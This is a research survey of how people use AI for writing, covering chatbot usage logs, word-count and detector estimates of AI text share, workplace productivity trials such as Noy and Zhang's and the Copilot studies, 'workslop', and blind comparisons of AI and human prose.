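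The most recent work figures use different categories, taken from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) still ranks creating written and visual materials first among work uses, though its share is declining. Rijo reports that by the October release, the leading use among Americans at work was making decisions, at about one request in five. Each category covers many topics, so a request for a memo recommending one supplier over another involves both making a decision and writing, but it gets only one label. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), requests to produce something, such as text, code or an analysis, are more than twice as common at work as elsewhere.

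Anthropic sorted requests to its chatbot Claude by occupation. In the company's first report, based on about a million conversations, 37.2 percent of queries belonged to computing and mathematical jobs and 10.3 percent to arts and media, the latter mainly for writing and editing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). A nurse's report or a lawyer's letter would probably have been counted under nursing or law, so the arts and media share can't be used to compare how much Claude's and ChatGPT's users wrote.

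Later reports also show Claude's uses spreading out. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of use in early 2026 than in November 2025. Even among researchers, whose work includes writing papers, the largest use was data analysis, at 33.7 percent of sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. Counting these outputs is better for studying writing than counting messages, because a letter that took six requests counts as one letter.

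All of these logs leave out a good deal of writing. OpenAI's consumer data exclude company accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that they probably underrepresent business use. The data also exclude people who have opted out of having their messages used for training, who may include many of those with confidential documents. Chatbot logs don't record when people accept suggestions from Grammarly. The Word figures that Microsoft published in 2026 cover tries, returning users and ratings, but not the kinds of text people wanted.

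Outsiders also have little say in which questions the companies answer. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), researchers can either rely on the companies' analyses, which reflect real use but often address the companies' own questions, or study public collections of chats, which lean toward casual use. Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its data, though its own staff collected the data for them.

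Even a complete log would end with the assistant's answer, so it wouldn't show whether a person who asked for a complaint letter sent it unchanged, copied one sentence or decided not to complain. Researchers have to start from the published texts to find out how much AI text reaches readers.

### Estimating the share of AI text from word counts

Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of half a million press releases involved AI, even though they often can't tell whether a particular one did. The method relies on models using some words much more often than people do, such as "nuanced", which appeared often in the scientific abstracts Llama wrote after later training.

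Suppose that the word "additionally" appears in 10 of every 1,000 sentences that people write, and in 60 of every 1,000 that a model writes. If a share *s* of the sentences in a collection comes from the model, the word's overall rate will be

rate = (1 − *s*)·10 + *s*·60

and therefore

*s* = (rate − 10)/(60 − 10)

If the word appears in 19 of every 1,000 sentences, *s* is 9/50, or 18 percent. This estimate doesn't require knowing which sentences a model wrote, and people who use the word often don't bias it, because the human rate of 10 per 1,000 already includes them. In practice, researchers find the share that best fits the rates of many words. They measure the human rates in texts published before ChatGPT, and the model's rates in texts they have a model write or rewrite.

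*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to four kinds of text published between January 2022 and September 2024.

| Kind of text | Number of texts | Estimated AI-assisted share by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints about financial products | 687,241 | about 18% |
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | up to 24% |
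| Job postings | 304.3 million | just under 10% in small firms |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | nearly 14% |

Among job postings, the share was higher in younger firms, and *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports up to 15 percent for companies that were both young and small. The complaints are perhaps the most interesting case, because members of the public, who don't have a company's communications budget, were using AI to argue with their banks. They did so across regions, and only slightly more in cities.

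These percentages are shares of text, not of writers, so an estimate of 18 percent could mean that 18 percent of people had AI write their whole complaint, or that many more had it improve a few sentences. The estimates also don't separate writing from rewriting. Liang and colleagues describe the text as "generated or modified" by language models, and a model can leave the same characteristic words in a paragraph it polishes as in one it writes from scratch.

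In all four kinds of text, the share rose quickly after ChatGPT's release and then leveled off in 2024. Liang and colleagues suggest that either most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so or newer models had become harder to detect. The formula shows why the method can't easily distinguish these explanations. With 15 percent AI text, "additionally" appears in 17.5 of every 1,000 sentences. If a new model uses the word in only 35 of every 1,000 sentences and the share of AI text rises to 30 percent, the overall rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 35, which is again 17.5. A researcher who still relies on the old model's rate would see no change, even though AI use had doubled.

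Changes in people's own vocabulary cause the opposite error. If people pick up words from the AI text they read, or follow a fashion, the human rate may rise from 10 to 14. The rate of 19 that gave an estimate of 18 percent would then correspond to only about 11 percent. Updating the human rate requires recent writing that is certainly free of AI, which is hard to find after several years of chatbots. The estimates for 2023 are therefore probably more trustworthy than any made today with the same word list.

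### How detectors work and how their errors add up

An AI-text detector classifies a single document as AI-written or human-written. Some detectors use a language model to measure how probable each token is, because AI text tends to consist of more probable tokens than human text. Others are classifiers trained on many examples of human and AI text to tell the two apart. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector labels a text AI-written. With a higher threshold, the detector mislabels fewer human texts but misses more AI text.

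The predictability test can mistake human writing for AI text, since people can write predictably too. Legal notices and weather reports are full of standard phrases, and someone writing in a second language may keep to common words. Short texts are harder to judge because they contain less evidence. The test can also miss AI text that a writer has rephrased by hand or run through a "humanizer" like the one Grammarly sells.

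A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and its miss rate is the share of AI texts it fails to flag. Both rates vary widely with the detector and the kind of text. An early detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26 percent of AI-written texts in the company's tests and flagged 9 percent of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July. Later detectors do much better, but even a small false-positive rate matters when most of the texts are human.

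Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 newspaper articles, and a detector correctly flags 90 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the human ones. It flags 64 articles, 45 by AI and 19 by people. The estimated AI share is therefore 6.4 percent instead of the true 5 percent, and people wrote about three in ten of the flagged articles.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the true share of AI articles. The detector will overstate AI use at a newspaper with very little AI text and understate it at one with a great deal. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 articles, the detector would flag about 29, nearly three times the true number. If AI wrote 500, the detector would flag 460, because it would miss more AI articles than it wrongly flagged human ones.

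Researchers can correct for this with the same formula as for word counts, by treating the detector's flag as if it were a word:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate)/(detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the first example this gives (0.064 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 5 percent. But the correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the detector flags 4 percent of human articles in this newspaper, perhaps because it prints many short notices, the same 64 flags imply a true share of only 2.8 percent. The false alarm rate can be checked by running the detector on the newspaper's articles from before 2022, where nearly every flag must be false. The corrected estimate still can't show which of the 64 articles are false alarms, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a detector against an individual writer.

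Word counts and detectors can find AI use only when AI wording remains in the finished text. If a writer asks a chatbot for objections to an argument, takes its advice on the order of the sections and then writes every sentence alone, neither method will detect the assistant's considerable influence. Both may also miss a light proofread. The estimates from published text therefore mainly cover drafting and heavy rewriting, while feedback and advice appear, from the logs, to be a large part of what people want.

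### What rewriting removes from a text

If AI text makes up a tenth or a quarter of some kinds of writing, it could visibly change their overall style. Sourati and colleagues studied this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which first appeared in 2025 and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they analyzed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories, essays and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts.

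The rewritten texts varied 21 to 50 percent less in complexity than the originals. This can happen without any change in average complexity, if a model makes plain writing more elaborate and elaborate writing plainer. The meaning seemed to change little, since the original and rewritten versions scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning in 87 percent of cases. Such scores are good at detecting a change of subject but can miss a weakened claim or a lost "not", so they don't show whether the writer would have agreed with every change.

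Sourati and colleagues then tested what the texts still revealed about their writers. Psychologists have found that how people use ordinary words is linked to their personality, age and values. The team trained computer models to guess such characteristics from writing, and these models were on average six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts. How much that matters depends on how accurate the models were on the original texts. If random guessing would be right half the time, a drop from 60 to 54 percent removes more than half of a model's advantage over guessing, while a drop from 90 to 84 percent removes 15 percent of it.

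Rewriting weakened some links between people's words and their traits more than others. It weakened the links between pronouns and extraversion, between words about friends and loyalty, and between words about the future and age. The links between negative emotion words and neuroticism, between religious words and a concern with purity, and between social words and gender survived. The reasons are still unknown. Rewriting may remove small grammatical habits and keep the subject matter, which would explain the results for pronouns and religious words, but not why the link for words about friends weakened while the one for social words survived.

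Weaker signals could matter to people who assess others by their writing, for instance in recruitment or mental healthcare. Some writers may welcome this, since an applicant might not want an employer's software to guess their age.

The rewriting experiment is good evidence that the models caused the changes, because it compares the same text before and after. But it is an extreme case, in that a model rewrote each text without the author there to reject changes. The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The collections of published text cover real use, but many other things changed in the same years, including what people wrote about and who posted. A fall in variety in these collections is therefore consistent with the experiment but doesn't prove that AI caused it.

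### Writers who move away from AI style

An average can also hide opposite changes in individual writers. In *Writing in Symbiosis* (NeurIPS 2025, Creative AI track), Doshi and Li followed individual authors from January 2021 to December 2024. Although the paper discusses creative writing, its data are public messages from the chat platform Discord and computer science preprints, not fiction.

Doshi and Li measured AI style by comparing how well two language models could predict a text. They trained the first, a version of GPT-2, only on text from before 2022. The second, Llama 3 8B, was also trained on text from the chatbot era. A text that the second model predicts well but the first predicts poorly has something in common with recent writing, and the researchers treat this gap as a sign of AI influence. They balanced the topics of the Discord messages before and after ChatGPT's release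 so that new topics would not be mistaken for a new style.

A clustering program sorted most of 2,100 Discord authors into three groups, which the researchers named. The "Adopters" (18 percent) moved toward the newer style, while the "Resistors" (21 percent) kept their old style or moved further from the newer one. The "Pragmatists" (41 percent) changed their style moderately but wrote more about AI. The remaining fifth fit none of the groups.

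The groups' names suggest deliberate choices, but nobody asked the people in them. Someone can write more like a chatbot after reading a lot of chatbot text, without ever using one. Any two samples of a person's messages also differ somewhat by chance, so a few people will seem to move in each direction even if no one has changed. Doshi and Li checked for this with a null model, which produced groups that were much less distinct than those in the real data (a score of 0.31 against 0.43). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the groups, but ordinary changes in how people chat might also play a part.

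The average gap rose by 23 percent on Discord and 15 percent in the preprints during early 2023, then fell from its peak by 18 and 12 percent, which leaves both about 1 percent above where they began. Doshi and Li attribute the fall to writers avoiding phrases that had become embarrassing, especially in formal papers, where editors and detectors were checking for them.

The timing of the model's training data may also explain the peak in the gap. Meta gives March 2023 as the end of Llama 3 8B's training text. Text from a model's training period is usually easier for it to predict, because the training data contains the same names, events and slang, and perhaps the same preprints. The gap would then rise until early 2023 and fall afterward, whatever writers did. Balancing the topics would remove only part of this effect. Repeating the measurement with a model trained on later text would be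 a simple test. If the peak moved to a later date, it would reflect the model's training and not a change in how people write.

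## Workplace trials of speed and quality

Usage records can't show whether an assistant helps, because the people who use one differ from those who don't. An employee with many reports to write may open Copilot more often and also produce more pages, whether or not Copilot saves time. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets the tool. If the groups with and without it are large enough, they will be alike on average in other ways, so a later difference in speed or quality is probably due to the tool.

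### Noy and Zhang's experiment with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated program, so that both groups had to make a similar effort. Participants earned a bonus for good work. Three professionals from the same occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from.

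On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. The ChatGPT group's grades were higher by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to lift an average text above about two-thirds of the control group's. A gain in both speed and quality is impressive because people who write faster usually write worse. These differences may understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and 10 to 20 percent of the control group did.

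Weaker writers gained the most. Those with low grades on the first task scored one to two points higher on the second, while those with high grades kept them and finished about 10 minutes sooner. Some people with low first grades had just been unlucky and would have improved anyway, but the control group shows how much of this to expect. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and only 0.14 in the ChatGPT group, so first grades predicted second grades much less well among people using ChatGPT.

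The gap narrowed largely because one program had written most of the texts. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who edited spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and longer editing didn't bring higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, which scored as well as the texts people had submitted with its help. The experiment gives no reason to think that the weaker writers' own skill had improved, even though they submitted better texts.

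The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, fairly generic prose and didn't depend on exact facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their company. Noy and Zhang expected smaller time savings in real jobs, where someone has to check the facts.

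### Whether stronger writers gain too

Later trials also found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers in some kinds of work. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 employees of a multinational industrial company did three tasks with or without generative AI. Those with AI were faster at all three. Their work was better and varied less in quality when they packaged existing knowledge or created something new, mainly because weaker performers improved, but it was worse and varied more when they had to acquire knowledge. An assistant may therefore make it harder for an employee to get findings right, even if it then helps present them well.

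*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which AI sped up the service and raised customers' ratings. The ratings of weaker and stronger agents also moved closer together. But the average gain can hide a decline in service quality among the best agents. Customers also had to try again about as often as before, so the higher ratings didn't mean that more problems were solved at the first attempt.

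Task difficulty also seems to matter. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people tend to benefit more as tasks become complex and open-ended. One exception it covers is an experiment in which skilled creative workers did worse when AI acted as a ghostwriter, because they stayed too close to its draft.

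### Copilot in ordinary office work

Experiments with set tasks leave out meetings, interruptions and the rest of office life. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon and colleagues tested Microsoft 365 Copilot under normal working conditions, with 7,137 workers at 66 firms that Microsoft had recruited. They randomly chose which workers got access and used the office software's logs to measure how people spent their time over six months.

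The clearest effect was on email. Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on it, and access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. That average includes people who had Copilot but rarely opened it. The researchers estimate that regular users saved 3.6 hours. They divided the average saving by 0.36, because access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. This method attributes the whole saving to regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time. The abstract gives a saving of two hours in the second half of the trial for the 80 percent who used Copilot at all.

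Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they weren't simply neglecting their inboxes. The figures cover both reading and writing, so some of the saving may have come from summaries of long threads.

Copilot did much less for documents. Time in Word didn't fall, and people didn't finish more documents. The average document took 187 hours from start to finish, counting nights and weekends, and access shortened this by about 5 hours, too little to distinguish from chance. However, regular users finished documents with several authors in about nine days instead of twelve. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have been more comfortable using Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft. Only 2,525 of the workers had used Word regularly before the trial, so the trial could have missed a modest saving. The documents might also have improved, but activity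 logs don't measure quality.

More recent data suggest a bigger effect on documents among heavy users. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) examined activity in the same Microsoft programs at several large companies. Relative to other workers' trends, people who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks increased actions such as creating content in Word by 21.2 percent and communication actions by 7.1 percent. But nobody assigned these people to use AI heavily, so a bigger workload could explain the increases. More actions in Word can also mean more corrections.

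### Reported and measured savings

Governments have mostly asked staff how much time they save. In the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 employees received licenses in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). To answer, they had to estimate how long their work would have taken without Copilot, which they never observed.

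The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, examined its staff's estimates more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 people kept a diary of what they did with Copilot, how long each task took, and how long they guessed it would have taken without it. About 70 percent of the licenses had gone to volunteers. The evaluators counted the time spent as a loss if the person didn't use the output, or had done the task only because Copilot was there. With this adjustment, the average saving fell only from 1.5 to 1.3 hours per document for drafting, but from 1.7 to 0.4 hours for editing.

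The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst graded the results without knowing which had been produced with Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
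| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |

In the diaries, people estimated that Copilot saved 0.2 hours (12 minutes) per email. In the timed test it saved 13 seconds, though the emails were better. Eleven people are far too few to establish the size of any effect, and the emails in the diaries may have been harder. Copilot users finished the slides almost eight minutes sooner, but their work was much less accurate, so time alone is a poor measure.

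A larger test of whether people can judge their own time savings comes from medicine, where some clinics use AI scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians, 86.5 percent of whom believed they were spending less time on documentation. Their beliefs had no overall association with the measured changes. In a comparison of two scribes with a control group, one cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 percent and the other had no statistically significant effect. Doctors may still value a scribe that lets them look at the patient, but their estimates are weak evidence of how much time it saves.

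### The time that checking takes

An assistant that drafts a whole document saves the most typing, but it also leaves the writer with the most text to check. *Work Agents* (2026) proposes counting all the effort that goes into an accepted piece of work, including specifying the task, supervising the agent, correcting the result and fitting it into the rest of the work. The made-up figures below show this effort, in minutes, for a two-page report sent to five colleagues.

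| Step | Written by hand | AI draft, checked | AI draft, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Drafting | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Correcting | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| **Writer's total** | **45** | **25** | **5** |
| Extra work for five readers | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| **Everyone's total** | **45** | **25** | **50** |

The assistant cuts drafting by 34 minutes, but writing instructions and doing extra checking and correction add 14, so a careful writer saves 20 minutes. A careless writer saves 40. If each of five readers then needs nine extra minutes to work out what is wrong, the group spends five minutes more than if the writer had written the report without the assistant. In a trial that timed only writers, the careless writer would appear twice as successful.

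Checking and correcting the text takes the writer 20 minutes and saves each reader nine minutes, so it saves time overall if there are three or more readers. With a single reader, skipping it would be quicker overall, provided that the reader catches every mistake.

Checking doesn't always take longer with AI. In the British diaries, staff said it took less time for 51 percent of emails but more time for 30 percent of slide decks. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, says checking can take a long time because checkers don't know whether any errors remain, whereas writers usually know when a draft is finished. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Feigh to argue that errors are erasing AI's productivity gains, a stronger claim than the trials support. A survey by Workday, which sells software to personnel departments, found that rework uses up nearly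 40 percent of the time saved, according to The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week*. That would leave about 60 percent, but the figure comes from business leaders' estimates.

There is still little evidence on writing agents. Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches databases and the web for signs that a scholar's research has had practical benefits, then drafts a sentence about each. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, two staff reviewers accepted or edited 81.7 percent of its findings. This rate can't be used to calculate time saved, because it includes sentences that reviewers mostly rewrote as well as those they left unchanged. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which findings were usable, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

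Two registered experiments address the gap more directly. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (2026) is a Harvard Business School study of how an agent's design affects quality and productivity at a large company. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* gives personnel and finance staff drafts with planted errors and tests whether staff catch more errors when they believe a human colleague wrote the draft. Neither registry entry reports results.

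### Workslop

In September 2025, researchers from Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp introduced the word "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated work that looks polished but has little substance. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes BetterUp as a leadership coaching platform. The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40 percent had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took about two hours to deal with. The company puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000. These two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40 percent who received workslop.

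BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. An infographic about the survey describes workslop as a failure of leadership and then recommends the company's platform with the line "That's what BetterUp is built for."

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that the survey lacks a comparison. People sent each other bad documents long before AI, and a colleague who sends careless AI text might otherwise have sent careless text of their own. The survey also covered only bad AI work, so it can't show whether AI saves time overall, and recipients had to guess whether AI was involved.

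In partial answer to the first objection, a BetterUp researcher told AB magazine that handling workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than it would if the sender hadn't used AI. But this makes the headline cost of $9 million look much too high. If only 20 of the 120 minutes are due to AI, the cost falls to about $1.5 million. The cost would be higher if AI also makes bad documents more common, which is plausible now that they take so little effort to produce.

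Other researchers have found the same complaint. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9 percent) said colleagues' use of AI shifted work to the recipient. One objected to polished drafts that nobody had verified, because "that moves the work of catching errors onto me". Fourteen complained about senders who attach a warning that the text is AI-generated and needs checking, which leaves the sender's job to the recipient. These answers show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how many hours recipients lose to it.

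Some people also spend part of the time they save on hiding their use of an assistant. One interviewee in *The Fabricated Front* (2026), who edits AI-generated reports before sending them to colleagues, mentioned adding a grammatical error to make the text look human-written.

### Longer periods and text that is hard to grade

Saving time on one task may not make an organization more productive. Some of the British civil servants used the time they saved for strategic work, while others took training or went for a lunchtime walk. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. A Danish study found average time savings of about 3 percent and no significant effect on hours or pay (Rowe, 2025, *Study: AI Chatbots Have "No Significant Impact" on Hours or Pay*).

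In the Copilot trial at 66 firms, most participants' close colleagues didn't have the tool, so teams had little reason to reorganize their work around it. Today's models are also far better than those in the trials of 2023 and 2024, so the savings could now be larger. But six months is too short to show whether employees who stop drafting become worse at judging drafts.

The trials are also limited by how well graders can judge a text. Even for the press releases and short reports in Noy and Zhang's experiment, the correlation between graders' marks for the same text was only 0.44. Legal and policy staff in the British trial found Copilot less suitable for their work, where one wrong word can matter more than the quality of the rest. Some participants in Noy and Zhang's follow-up survey used ChatGPT for employees' recommendation letters. A grader can score such a letter for clarity and tone,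 but would have to know the employee to tell whether the praise was deserved.

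## Blind comparisons of AI and human prose

Noy and Zhang's experiment was a blind comparison, meaning the graders didn't know which press releases ChatGPT had helped to write. Blinding matters because people tend to rate a story lower when they believe AI wrote it, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Blind comparisons of style mostly use fiction and literary essays, which leave more room for disagreement than press releases do.

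### How judges rate prose

Judges can use a rubric to score each text on qualities such as coherence and originality, or they can read two texts and pick the better one. Scores depend heavily on who gives them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers score AI-written paragraphs from 1 to 10, and one writer's median score was 7 while another's was 2. Choosing between two texts avoids this problem, because a harsh judge and a generous one can pick the same text, but it doesn't show whether the preferred text is good.

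Researchers often measure agreement between judges with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. If both answers are about equally common, two judges who guess will agree half the time, so

kappa = (agreement − 0.5)/0.5

If two judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.4 means that they pick the same text 70 percent of the time, and a kappa of 0.1 means 55 percent.

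Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to judge instead. This has worked poorly for prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five collections of human choices between texts and found that leading models did little better than chance at picking the text that people preferred. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities. On a scale where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical, agreement was above 0.30 only for elaboration, and it was 0.01 for surprise.

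Newer models may be better judges, but the evidence is about research ideas, not style. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on qualities such as novelty and soundness. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with one another (0.57). For the weakest model judge, the correlation with the experts was 0.43.

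### Seven faults that editors marked

To find out what is wrong with AI prose, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had eight trained writers edit 200 AI paragraphs and label each problem in their own words. The researchers grouped the 50 labels into seven categories. Then 18 writers, three of them from the first group, edited 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and assigned each edit to one of the categories.

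They made 8,035 edits, or about eight in each paragraph of roughly 200 words. Of these, 28 percent fixed awkward wording, 20 percent poor sentence structure, 18 percent needless exposition and 17 percent clichés. Most of the rest fixed overwrought description, lack of detail or tense errors.

This invented paragraph has all seven faults:

> The bakery was a cathedral of flour and forgotten mornings. As Nora stepped inside, a wave of memories washes over her, and the silence seemed to deepen, and she felt a mix of grief and gratitude, and she ran a finger along the counter. Her father had left so many things behind. He was gone, and everything here reminded her of him.

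An editor might change it to this:

> The bakery had been shut since March. Nora ran a finger along the counter and it came up white. Her father used to wipe that counter every night, even the night the river got into the cellar. The order pad was still by the till, and the top sheet listed two rye loaves for Mrs. Petrie.

| Fault | Example in the first version |
|---|---|
| Purple prose | "a cathedral of flour and forgotten mornings" |
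| Cliché | "a wave of memories" |
| Tense inconsistency | "stepped", then "washes" |
| Awkward wording | "seemed to deepen", where "deepened" would do |
| Poor sentence structure | four clauses strung together with "and" |
| Lack of detail | "so many things" |
| Needless exposition | "everything here reminded her of him" |

An editor can cut the first six words of a cliché without knowing the story, but this editor had to invent the river and the rye loaves. In the study, about 30 percent of the edits that weren't deletions changed the meaning.

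The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the editors' quality scores did not differ significantly between them. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15 percent of the AI paragraphs. Phrases such as "a mix of" and "a sense of" were common in the AI text but rare or absent in the published paragraphs the researchers had based the writing instructions on.

Those word counts are in some ways better evidence than the edits, because they include a human comparison. Nobody edited the published paragraphs, and an editor paid to improve a paragraph will find something to change in almost any text. The researchers had also told the first eight editors that a model wrote the text. When three editors worked on the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits and the other two about 6, and they sometimes gave the same phrase different labels. For example, one editor labeled a simile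 a cliché, while another labeled it needless exposition.

### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs with passages by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). Each passage had to imitate the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, in up to 450 words. The writers and the models received the same prompt, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

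The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on chosen texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn these descriptions back into that author's prose, leaving out the passages used in the test. The legality of this kind of training is disputed.

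The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. To judge quality, they chose the better-written of two excerpts, one human and one AI. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt.

| Test | Trained writers | General readers |
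|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models, style | 74% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly preferred human prose to that of the prompted models, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' prose to human prose. General readers preferred the prompted models' writing to human writing for quality, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference.

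The study's headline figures are odds ratios, which make these differences look larger. If readers choose the AI text with probability *p*, its odds of winning are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the human text's odds are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = (*p*/(1 − *p*))²

General readers judging quality chose the fine-tuned text over the human text about 70% of the time, so *p* is about 0.70 and the odds ratio is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. The table's figures for prompted models come from applying the same formula to the published odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers' preference for human text over prompted text as six- to eightfold, but by this calculation the writers chose the human excerpt between two and a half and three times as often as the AI one.

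Counting votes by panel has a similar effect. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 general readers and counts the text with the most votes as the winner of each pair. By that count, trained writers preferred human prose to prompted AI prose in 82.7 percent of pairs. If three judges each prefer the human text 73 percent of the time and choose independently, the majority will prefer it about 82 percent of the time.

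The fine-tuned models' excerpts won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so their advantage didn't depend on a few who were easy to imitate. But there were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, each compared with three human ones. The human writers also had to imitate someone else, so the experiment didn't test the models against the same people writing as themselves, or against an imitated author such as Atwood. The researchers left out the authors' original work because readers might recognize it.

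### Why trained writers and general readers disagreed

Judges had to explain their choices. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers often praised a text for flowing well or being easy to follow, while trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and what a detail revealed about a character. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although Wallace was famous for writing long sentences.

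*Bot or not*, a preprint by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, fits this explanation. In its first study, 1,498 adults each read either a human or an AI story, and the AI story was rated better and more absorbing. Weisberg has suggested that AI writing is easier to process, partly because the AI stories usually stated their themes outright. Writers with an MFA would probably consider such statements needless exposition.

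Trained writers were also much more put off than general readers by text that looked like AI output. The detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained writers were much less likely to choose those with higher detector scores, while general readers' choices varied far less with the score. Clichés explained about 16 percent of this effect on trained writers. Clichés and the other two features that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured together explained about 25 percent, leaving most of the effect unexplained.

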